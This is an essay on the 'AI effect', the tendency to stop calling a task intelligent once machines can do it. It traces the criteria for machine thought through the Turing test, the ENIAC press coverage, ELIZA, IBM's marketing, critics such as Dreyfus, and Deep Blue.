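# Public reluctance to say that computers think, and the changing criteria for machine thought

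## The claim that the criteria for machine thinking keep changing

The AI effect, a term from artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, is the pattern in which a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the standard example. Klowden and Tao recount in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that people long treated skill at chess as a good measure of intelligence, but largely abandoned this "chess test" after programs beat chess masters by searching mechanically through possible moves and replies. They think much the same has happened to the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person, now that language models can pass it.

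The general claim is that people keep changing their criteria for machine thinking. When a computer does something that they had said would take thought, they reply that it isn't really thinking and name some other feat that would be. AI researchers usually make the claim as a complaint that the doubters have made up their minds and adjust their reasons to fit. The doubters can answer that chess turned out to be a bad test, and that it is sensible to drop bad tests. Each account could be true of some doubters.

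### Where the claim comes from

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the early AI history *Machines Who Think*, made the complaint most fully in 1979. She said that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple informal problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" (quoted in O'Toole, *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, 2024).

The shorter version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also from 1979, credits him with "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". According to Tesler's online *CV*, what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

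These claims differ because "AI" is the name of a research field, and a solved problem can move to another field without anyone changing their mind about thinking. O'Toole's example is symbolic mathematics, where early AI researchers made so much progress on programs to factorise polynomials and to integrate that the subject moved into the study of algorithms. Many of the sayings that O'Toole collects are about this sort of relabelling, including an anonymous one from 1982 ("If it's useful, it isn't AI") and the famous line in the title, which he can trace back only to October 2011, when a writer credited it to the late AI pioneer John McCarthy. Such sayings are poor evidence of what anyone believes thinking is, though McCorduck's sentence and Tesler's own wording do bear on that question.

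Tesler also suggested a motive: many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) similarly suspected, from the fury that people bring to the subject, that they were defending human superiority. This is a plausible guess, but it comes from one side of the argument, since McCorduck was friends with several founders of AI. Her mention of a "chorus" also leaves open how many critics there were and whether the same ones objected each time.

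### Four words that people run together

Part of the trouble is that people who say "it isn't really thinking" may be denying any of at least four things: intelligence, thinking, understanding or consciousness. Intelligence is skill at solving problems and reaching goals, which others can measure by results. Thinking is the activity of working something out, weighing options or drawing a conclusion. Understanding something means grasping what it is about and why it holds, well enough to explain it and use it in a new case. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Philosophers dispute all of these rough everyday definitions, and many writers use "thinking" and "intelligence" interchangeably, but the definitions are enough to show that the four words can mean different things.

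A newborn baby is conscious but can solve almost no problems. Someone can say that a chess program plays intelligently, since it wins, but doesn't understand chess, since it can't explain its moves or apply what it learned elsewhere. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to see more and more cases in which the ability to prove theorems is separate from the reasoning needed to discover and understand the proofs. A mathematician can call such a system brilliant and say it understands nothing without contradicting herself, though she may be wrong.

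Whether machines can think can depend on how "thinking" is defined. In a set of questions and answers on *Machines Who Think* (1979), McCorduck says they cannot if thinking takes place only inside the human cranium, but they can if thinking means making difficult judgements, choosing among plausible alternatives and acting on the choice.

A critic who said in 1970 that chess takes intelligence can say today that chess programs are not conscious without contradicting herself, but if she said in 1970 that chess takes consciousness, she would have to explain the apparent inconsistency. Psychologists often group these judgments under the term mind attribution, which means judging that something has mental capacities such as thought, intention or feeling. The term is convenient, but a person may attribute thought to a machine without attributing feeling to it.

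### The Turing test and Turing's forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if common usage fixed the meaning of the words, the answer would have to come from a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game because he wanted to avoid arguments about words.

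Turing's game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows the others only as X and Y. C asks them questions and must decide which of them is the man. The answers are typewritten so that C can't identify the players by voice. A tries to make C choose wrongly, while B tries to help C, probably by telling the truth. Turing then has a machine take A's part and asks whether C will be wrong as often as before. He substitutes this question for the question of whether machines can think. Later in the paper he gives B's part to a man, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test.

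The interrogator can raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is off by a hundred, a mistake a tired person might make. Turing hid the players because he thought their appearance irrelevant and didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. He granted that a machine might lose the game and still think, because its thinking might be very different from a person's. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said he did not want to define thinking. Several listeners complained about that, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

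The first of two forecasts in Turing's 1950 paper is about performance. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool about three interrogators in ten, whereas an interrogator who guessed would be wrong half the time. In the 1952 broadcast, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with no questions barred.

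Turing's other forecast is about language. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he believed that by about 2000 "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to ...".

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* takes this to mean that people would generally accept computers as thinking by around 2000. That is slightly too strong, since people also let a remark go uncontradicted when they take it as a figure of speech or don't care. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) links Turing's two forecasts by arguing that, because the judges were ordinary people, a machine's success would mark the moment when public perception had changed. I don't think Turing's wording fully supports that link.

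A judge in the game takes the machine for a person because she doesn't know what it is, but the forecast about usage concerns people who know they are talking about a machine. A machine could therefore fool every judge without changing how people talk about machines.

### Refusal, evasion and revision

Suppose that three people watch a computer beat a chess champion, and all three say that it isn't thinking.

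One kind of critic believes that no performance could ever count as thinking. Turing discussed a religious form of this view, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God gave to people but not to machines. Some listeners to the 1952 broadcast agreed, calling thinking "the God-given prerogative of man". In a secular form of the view, a critic in The American Scholar argues that a computer can do everything we know how to order it to do, which explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thought while critics keep denying that they are thought. Someone who refuses on principle may be closed to evidence but isn't inconsistent, because they never set a test that they could later change.

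Another of the three used to say that a machine able to beat a chess champion would be thinking. Now that such a machine exists, she is reluctant to say that it thinks, and says a machine would have to write a good novel instead. Nothing she has learned about chess explains the change. She changed her criterion (the condition a machine must meet for her to count it as thinking) to avoid concluding that the chess machine thinks.

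The remaining spectator also expected champion-level chess to require thought, but he has since learned that the program searches enormous numbers of positions and can do nothing else. He decides that chess was a poor test, because it is possible to win without any of the insight he had valued it for. He too has changed his criterion, and if he is right about chess, the change was justified.

Finding out how a program works seems to lower people's opinion of it, whatever they find. Turing wrote in a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves, that one man may consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes an observer who learns the inner workings of an impressive program, thinks "I could have written that", and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. If any complete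 explanation would have this effect, including one of the human brain, then having seen the mechanism is not by itself a reason to deny that a program thinks. Anyone who revises the criteria on seeing the mechanism has to say which feature of it disqualifies the program, and whether they would hold the same feature against a person.

A whole community's criteria for intelligence can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) gives the example of arithmetic. Because calculating machines made correct sums available to everybody, people stopped counting the skill as part of intelligence, and it became less common in intelligence tests. This gradual change in a word's meaning, called definitional drift, does not require prejudice against machines, since it also lowers the standing of people who calculate quickly.

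Showing that a person or community has evaded the conclusion that a machine thinks therefore requires four conditions. They must have stated the criterion before a machine met it. They must have presented it as sufficient for thinking, since meeting one requirement among several would not show that a machine thinks. A machine must then have met the criterion as stated. Finally, the same person or community must have dropped it without new information about why it was a bad criterion.

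Chess is a weaker example of changing criteria than its fame suggests. Gonçalves writes that Turing was happy with chess as a first testbed, but that his critics in 1949 dismissed it as rule-bound and asked for mastery of language. Those critics had never accepted chess, so they can't have abandoned it when machines got good at it. The apparent shift from chess to language partly reflects disagreement between people with different criteria. Once a machine has met one group's criterion, the people still objecting are the ones who had asked for something else, so it can look as if a single set of criteria has changed.

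People can also disagree in good faith about whether a program has passed even Turing's test, the most famous criterion, on the terms he set. In 1951 Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically grew into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating", and Gonçalves concludes that a machine engineered specially to pass does not qualify. Yet in 1952 Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

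More recently, Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain and defend the creative process behind a proof or an artwork can still separate human from AI work. They also ask whether we would have to change the criterion again if machines managed that too. A fair test of the claim needs dated statements like this, although Klowden and Tao don't say they would accept that a machine meeting this criterion thinks.

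### The ELIZA effect

People also tend to credit programs with more understanding or feeling than they have, which is called the ELIZA effect. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes it as an inclination to attribute human characteristics such as intelligence or consciousness to systems that mimic human expression or behaviour just well enough.

The name comes from ELIZA, a conversation program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in a 1966 paper. It scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep whatever word came between "you" and "me" and return "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it fell back on phrases such as "please go on", as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist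 Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* explains. Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the knowledge and insight come from the speaker.

McCorduck saw something like this at Stanford in 1965, when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov tried a program of this type called Doctor. He began by typing that he was a bit tired, and soon he was disclosing worries about his wife and children while embarrassed students looked on. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, so the scene shows how easily people respond to a machine as they would to a listener, even without believing that it is one.

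Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, and thinks Turing kept experts off the jury because he expected them to explain intelligence away. One person can show both effects within minutes, like Weizenbaum's observer, who is first dazzled and then dismissive. But calling either reaction a mistake requires knowing how much the program really understands. This is easy to judge for ELIZA because Weizenbaum published its rules, but much of the debate about language models is over this question.

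### What different kinds of evidence can show

Newspapers, lectures and papers from the 1940s onwards record which criteria people stated and when, though mostly for people with access to print. Statements by the same person before and after a machine passes a test come closest to showing evasion. Surveys can show how many people say that computers think, and so whether Turing's forecast about usage has come true. But a survey of different people each year can't show that any one of them changed their mind.

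Experiments are better at finding causes. If researchers show two randomly chosen groups the same piece of work and tell only one group that a machine made it, a reliable difference in the ratings comes from the label. If Tesler's guess about motive is right, people should also change the criteria when they judge animals, or people whom others have refused credit for thinking, so comparisons with those cases help test his guess. Whether a particular change of criterion was justified is a philosophical question that counting opinions cannot settle.

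## The historical record, 1946 to 1976: newspapers, computer makers and critics

On 14 February 1946 the US War Department invited reporters to Philadelphia to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculating machine that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had built for the Army in secret. The mathematician Arthur Burks told them he was going to add 5,000 numbers, and pushed a button. ENIAC finished in a second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of an artillery shell that would have spent 30 seconds in the air. People needed three days to do the same calculation.

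Many of the next day's newspapers called ENIAC a brain. The New York World-Telegram called it a "Magic Brain", the Newark Star Ledger a "Computing Super-Brain", and the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin an "Electronic Brain" that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Popular Mechanics followed in June with "It Thinks With Electrons". The people who denied that ENIAC could think were mostly those who had built it or paid for it. AI researchers later complained of nearly the reverse, that outsiders refused to be impressed by programs that impressed their makers.

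### The ENIAC headlines

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, took these examples from a collection of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles published in 1946 and 1947. She worked mainly from the headlines, because earlier research had stressed how important they were in drawing readers and forming opinion. She noted the nouns and adjectives editors used for the machine and the verbs they used for what it did. Five nouns recurred (brain, robot, human, calculator and computer), as did four attributes (fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious). Martin concluded that the press shaped how Americans saw computers for decades.

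Her examples better support a weaker claim. She gives no count for each category, so her study can't show what share of newspapers credited ENIAC with thought. Of the roughly three dozen headlines she reprints, she files eleven under "calculator or computer", and only two apply the verb "think" to the machine. She also codes some headlines generously. For example, she files "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man" under "brain", though the brain is the inventor's. The only reprinted headline with the word "conscious" is "Hill Men Helped Make ENIAC Atom-Conscious", which looks like a joke by a Los Alamos newspaper about the machine's work on nuclear weapons.

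The clippings come from the records of a later lawsuit over the computer, which included the personal papers of ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly. Martin assumes they are representative. They do at least come from all over the US, so "brain" was clearly a common label. It is harder to tell whether editors meant it literally.

The corrections began on the same day, sometimes in the same articles. The New York Journal-American, under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", reported the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace "original, creative, human thinking" and that minds like Einstein's would still have to formulate the mathematical ideas. Mauchly told the Baltimore Sun much the same, adding that the machine would free scientists from the drudgery of long calculations. That October he explained to a high school algebra student that a calculating machine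 doesn't know how to do algebra, only arithmetic. Because somebody must first work out which arithmetic it should do, he wrote, bigger and faster machines would make mathematical training more necessary.

In Britain the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tried out ENIAC, described it in the journal Nature as "An Electronic Calculating Machine". The Times of London ran the story under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree wrote in to object, and the newspaper printed his letter under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". But in the same week, the British government's research department announced a planned computer in a press release about "a New Automatic Brain".

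A wish to sell computers can't explain the denials of 1946 either. Martin suggests that the Army held the press conference partly to answer scientists who thought ENIAC was a waste of money, and to win support for spending on its successor. Claiming that ENIAC could think would have served that purpose very well, but the War Department still said that it didn't replace creative thinking.

### Builders who disagreed

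The early corrections were fairly narrow. The statement that ENIAC would not replace original thinking left open whether it did some unoriginal thinking. By 1950 some builders were blunter. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quoted Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computing laboratory, as saying that computers "can't think any more than a stone."

Aiken's case rested on how much work people did before the machine started. The Air Force had asked his laboratory how fast a new four-engined bomber should fly to use the least fuel, at every altitude and load and with various numbers of engines running. One of Aiken's mathematicians spent two days breaking the problem into steps and punching them into tape. The Mark II computer then produced 7,920 results in 36 hours. By hand, the whole job would have taken the mathematician a month of working around the clock.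 Aiken held that all the thinking took place in the first two days and that the machine only saved time.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener of MIT disagreed. The same machines remembered, chose between methods and corrected their own mistakes, and he called a calculating machine "a mechanized thought process". He also compared an electrical impulse circulating out of control to a nervous breakdown.

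Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and an energetic organiser of the new computing profession, went further in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949), the first popular book on computers. His criterion was very easy to meet. According to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, he counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another, and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from relays, two light bulbs and two paper-tape readers. Berkeley thought that switching in a machine differed in complexity from switching among nerve cells but was the same kind of process.

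This makes the usual story about changing criteria more awkward for AI researchers. If every working computer already thinks, no special field is needed to make one think. In the mid-1950s, the founders of AI chose harder tasks for their programme, such as using language, forming concepts and learning. One of them, Herbert Simon, held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or processed a payroll. Communications of the ACM calls this a retreat from the more radical idea that all digital computers think. Arithmetic dropped out of the definition of thinking first, and believers in machine intelligence helped to remove it. Those who later complained that critics kept narrowing the definition had therefore inherited one that their own side had already narrowed. But most of the believers who narrowed it were not the people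 who, like Edmund Berkeley, had counted arithmetic as thinking, so they were not abandoning a test they had set themselves.

Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, dispute Martin's claim that sober scientists were correcting excitable journalists. They screened about 1,800 articles published in Scientific American and New Scientist between 1950 and 1975, read about 200 closely, and found that researchers themselves supplied many of the comparisons between computers and brains. The mathematician John Kemeny, for example, wrote in 1955 that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between people and machines. Martin's evidence is mostly from 1946 and theirs is later, so both accounts may be right about their own period, but only some computer makers denied that their machines could think.

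### How a computer stopped being a person

Until the 1940s, the word "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. During the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory trained about 100 computers, mostly women with college degrees and an aptitude for mathematics, to prepare firing tables with desk calculators. Each combination of gun and shell required calculating 2,000 to 4,000 trajectories.

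When Mauchly proposed his machine in 1942, he called it an "electronic calculator" or an "electronic computor". The adjective made clear that he didn't mean a person. The New York Times still used it in February 1946, in the headline "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Martin says that after the ENIAC announcement the dictionary definition changed from a person who calculates to an electronic device that does so. She names no dictionary, and the change was probably slower than she suggests, since The Saturday Evening Post was still mixing "computers" with "robots", "calculators" and "computing machines" in 1950. IBM called its 650 of the 1950s a data processing machine rather than a computer, according to Jeremy Norman's *HistoryofInformation.com*.

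The word "computer" has undergone unusually complete definitional drift, since its old meaning, a person with a desk calculator, has almost disappeared. While it had that meaning, nobody needed to ask whether computers could think. Once machines did the work, their makers described it as "drudgery" and "tedious detail". This could be an early case of a task losing standing because a machine could do it, but officers and engineers could equally have talked about the women's work this way all along. To decide between these explanations, we would need statements from before ENIAC about whether preparing firing tables required thought.

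### Why companies preferred a stupid computer

Once businesses began to buy computers in the early 1950s, the word "brain" became a commercial problem. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* recounts that the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about it in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, an angry boss shouts at an employee, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the company has an electronic brain for that. Before buying a computer, firms usually had efficiency experts study each employee's work. Workers who had to explain their routine tasks to these experts doubted managers' promises about jobs.

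The industry responded with a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that the electronic brain destroyed jobs. A 1961 government study of 20 companies gave the industry some support, finding that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had lost their jobs. Yood thinks this result makes the companies look better than they should, because some of them moved people to other departments or waited for female employees to marry or become pregnant and leave.

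The 1957 film *Desk Set* offered similar reassurance. A computer arrives in the research department of a television network and mistakenly dismisses everyone, including the head of the network. Katharine Hepburn's character fixes it with a bobby pin. According to Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, the film's message was that computers were "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters". He adds that many real office workers in the audience had more to fear than Hepburn's character did.

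Computer makers played down the idea that their machines could think, but they still promoted the machines' power. In 1961 the president of Remington Rand, a major computer manufacturer, told a conference that one top American physicist with the right computer could reportedly out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

The best-known story about the industry's motives is about IBM, whose researchers in the 1950s wrote programs that played checkers and chess and proved geometry theorems. The press loved the programs, but according to McCorduck's history of AI, quoted in NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, stockholders demanded to know why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too psychologically threatening to buy. IBM therefore ran a hard-sell campaign presenting the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron" that could only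 do what people told it to.

Other evidence supports part of this. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that IBM's interest in AI cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for it. It gives no reason for the change, so the claim that customers were frightened rests on McCorduck's account. It also says that work on checkers and chess continued, whereas NCCU says IBM suspended its AI projects. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, was still connected with IBM in 1964, when the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) described him as a consultant to the company's director of research.

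IBM was reassuring the public before it became famous for game-playing computers. In 1950 its president, Thomas J. Watson, was already saying that no machine could take the place of the scientist. The sales department may have made such denials louder and cruder, but it didn't invent them. A commercial motive for saying that computers can't think doesn't make the claim false, and Aiken, who worked at a university, was making it too.

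### Armer's list of objections

Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had shown how a computer could play chess, told The Saturday Evening Post in 1950 that such machines would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept of thinking". He was forecasting the AI effect some twenty years before Tesler's version of it.

J. Meszar, also of Bell Laboratories, faced the same choice in 1953 and took the second option. He rejected the idea of mechanised thinking and accepted that many kinds of mental work would therefore have to stop counting as thinking once machines could do them. He announced this policy in advance, which was honest, but it meant that no achievement by a machine could ever count as evidence that it thinks.

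Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, quoted Meszar's remark in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. The paper appeared in 1960 and again in a 1963 collection, *Computers and Thought*. Armer set out seven arguments against machine intelligence and answered them, though he admitted that he had once denied it himself. He blamed some of the hostility on exaggerated claims for the machines and on rivalry.

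One of Armer's examples is a discussant who demanded that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians had been trying for three centuries, and none succeeded until the 1990s. The demand is reasonable enough as a sufficient condition for thinking, because a machine that met it would have done something extraordinary. But if the discussant meant it as a necessary condition, then nobody alive in 1960 could think either. A very hard test sounds fair as a sufficient condition but evasive as a necessary one, and critics and believers often failed to say which they meant.

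Newell and Simon put Shannon's dilemma in terms of creativity. Burck quotes their argument that creating means producing "effective surprise", in the creator as well as in others. A computer with a large program, a rich supply of inputs and the ability to modify itself might one day do this. If it did, people would have to call it creative or change their definition of creativity.

According to Burck, critics thought Newell and Simon's definition was wrong from the start because it left out motives and emotions. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thought is part of a person's growth, is bound up with feelings, and serves many motives at once, even when someone seems to be concentrating on a single thing. He found none of these features in any existing or proposed program. Someone who held to Neisser's conditions today would not be changing criteria, but would still have to argue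 that thinking requires all three.

### Explaining and explaining away

Samuel's checkers program learned from experience by storing past positions with their outcomes and adjusting how it judged new ones. By 1964 it consistently beat him. Samuel was unimpressed, although he knew the program best and had the most reason to be proud of it. He told Burck that the program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected the same to be true of a championship chess program, which nobody had yet written.

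Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, generalised from this kind of reaction in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He wrote that "intelligence" seemed to him to mean little more than "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem can seem trivial once one really understands the proof. If he was right, calling a machine intelligent reflects the observer's ignorance as much as the machine's abilities, and researchers will lose credit for each success when they explain it.

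Weizenbaum imagined an observer who learns how a program works and then moves it to the shelf for curios. He welcomed this effect, and published an explanation of how ELIZA worked so that readers would reassess it in the same way.

Besides matching keywords and templates, ELIZA had two devices that made it seem attentive. Weizenbaum ranked the keywords, so that when a sentence contained several, the program responded to the one he had judged most important. The program also stored a few of the user's earlier remarks. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, a woman says that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", for which ELIZA has no keyword. The program retrieves her earlier remark and responds by asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply seems to show insight into her life, but the program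 has only changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" in the old sentence and put a stock phrase in front of it.

Weizenbaum reported that it was very hard to convince some users that ELIZA was not human. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he added that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like ELIZA could develop into automatic therapy. These reactions disturbed him, and he spent much of his later career as a critic of AI.

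The secretary surely knew that ELIZA was only a program, but she still wanted privacy, so explanation does not always destroy the impression of a mind. What an explanation reveals also varies. Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA showed that the program contained no knowledge about boyfriends, so users who thought it understood them were mistaken. Samuel's account of his checkers program did not cast doubt on its skill, and showed only that the program had acquired that skill differently from a human player. Minsky's remark fits Samuel's program much better than ELIZA.

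### The critics, and what the promoters had promised

Mortimer Taube, an information scientist, attacked the field in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). He complained that enthusiasts treated proposals as achievements, and that nobody had shown that human thought could be reduced to the formal operations computers perform. Natale and Ballatore count him among the critics who found the field's assumptions simplistic and philosophically naive.

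The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for RAND, where Armer worked. Dreyfus saw that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each succeeded early with simple cases and then struggled to get any further. Researchers took the first success as a step towards full intelligence, but he replied that by the same reasoning a man who climbs a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He argued that people rely on more than a search through possibilities. They have a background awareness that draws their attention to what matters, they tell the essential from the inessential, and they tolerate ambiguity without first having to remove it.

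In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attributed researchers' confidence in spite of these difficulties to four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind follows rules, that all knowledge can be written down formally, and that the world consists of separate facts. He thought each was either false or unsupported, and that human intelligence depends on having a body, needs and a familiar situation to act in. This is a serious argument about how minds work, and he made it before machines could do most of the things in question. He aimed it chiefly at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, so it doesn't automatically apply to machines built in other ways. According to Natale and Ballatore, the AI community ostracised him for it.

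The critics also had good reason to distrust the promoters' predictions. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or statements about them. Three years before the deadline, he told Burck that he stood by the forecast. A computer defeated the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Minsky said in 1964 that a machine capable of "a reasonable conversation" might be ten years away, or five if researchers worked hard, but might never come if they loafed.

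According to the National Research Council, researchers' bold visions turned into excessive claims as they reached the public. Natale and Ballatore found that writers on AI regularly responded to its current failures with promises about the near future. They also found a 1960 magazine article suggesting that AI might help find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be described as an error in a control system.

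Anyone who heard these promises in 1960 and looked at the programs in 1970 could reasonably conclude that the field tended to mistake small successes for large ones, and had reason to examine the next announcement closely. Some of what AI researchers heard as moving the goalposts was probably such caution. But being right about the timetable did not make Taube or Dreyfus right about what machines could ever do. A machine did eventually win at chess, as Simon had predicted, though decades later than he expected.

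### What ordinary readers believed

Almost everyone in this record wrote for a living, built computers or sold them. Martin argues that newspapers gave the public inflated hopes for electronic brains, and that disappointment followed. By 1971 The New York Times was reporting that computers had proved less useful than some of their supporters had expected. But a headline shows what an editor thought would attract readers, and a reader could take "electronic brain" as a figure of speech, or read on to the paragraph in which Mauchly denied it. Yood infers from magazine cartoons that many people were worried, but the cartoons likewise show what editors expected people to laugh at.

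Specialist magazines are no better a guide to public opinion. Natale and Ballatore acknowledge that they can't say precisely who read the magazines they studied, and that Scientific American was aimed at experts. Martin also uses opinion surveys, but the earliest dates from 1963, seventeen years after the ENIAC headlines. One of the few ordinary people from 1946 in her material is the algebra student who wrote to Mauchly, and she prints only Mauchly's reply.

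## What was said before and after machines mastered chess, Go and conversation

The main weakness of the usual story of the AI effect is that it pairs one person's remark from the 1970s with someone else's from the 1990s, as if a single critic had changed position. It does this because few people left statements from both before and after a machine met their criterion.

Chess offers the best evidence because several well-known people stated their views on computer chess long before a computer beat the world champion, and reporters asked some of them again in the 1990s.

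### What people expected of a champion program

Hubert Dreyfus may never have made the most repeated prediction. According to the chess history *MacHack Attack*, he asserted in 1965 that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old child. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) cites narrower claims from his book, that a program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and that in 1965 no available program could beat an amateur. Both claims are about the programs of the day, not about what later ones might do.

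In 1967 Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, which AI researchers enjoyed. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one called "Nor Can Dreyfus". But Dreyfus had not said that a program able to beat him would be thinking, so losing didn't oblige him to say that this one was.

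In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs might one day do so, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. If invited to play, one of them might reply that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and see it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change as AI developed.

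He claimed that if a program can beat anyone at chess, it is generally intelligent. A champion program that could do nothing else would prove him wrong about chess, and nobody would have to call it generally intelligent.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

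*Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) identifies Deep Blue's main method as minimax search with alpha-beta pruning. The program generates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line with a formula that weighs features such as the pieces left on the board. It then works backwards to choose a move, assuming that each side will choose the move that scores best for that side. Pruning saves computation without changing the result, because once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the remaining replies to that move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

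Deep Blue did much better in 1997, and Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, in their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, attribute most of the improvement to chess knowledge. IBM had also doubled the machine's speed since the first match, but they estimate that each extra ply of search (one move by one side) multiplied the work by four or five, so the extra speed would have added half a ply at most. Deep Blue had a large library of openings and a better scoring formula. It could also recognise different kinds of position and adjust the formula to suit, so that a bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had worked full-time on this knowledge since August 1996.

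Deep Blue did more than search, but it was still extremely narrow. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the 1996 version couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one (Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

### What they said about Deep Blue

"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told The New York Times in February 1996, more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. "Now, I realize it doesn't." The Spokesman-Review reprinted the article as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Hofstadter said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

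Hofstadter said openly that he had changed his mind, and he had a good reason, although his remark sounds like a clear example of the AI effect. In 1979 he had claimed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Deep Blue had no general intelligence and was close to beating everyone, so he had to give up that claim.

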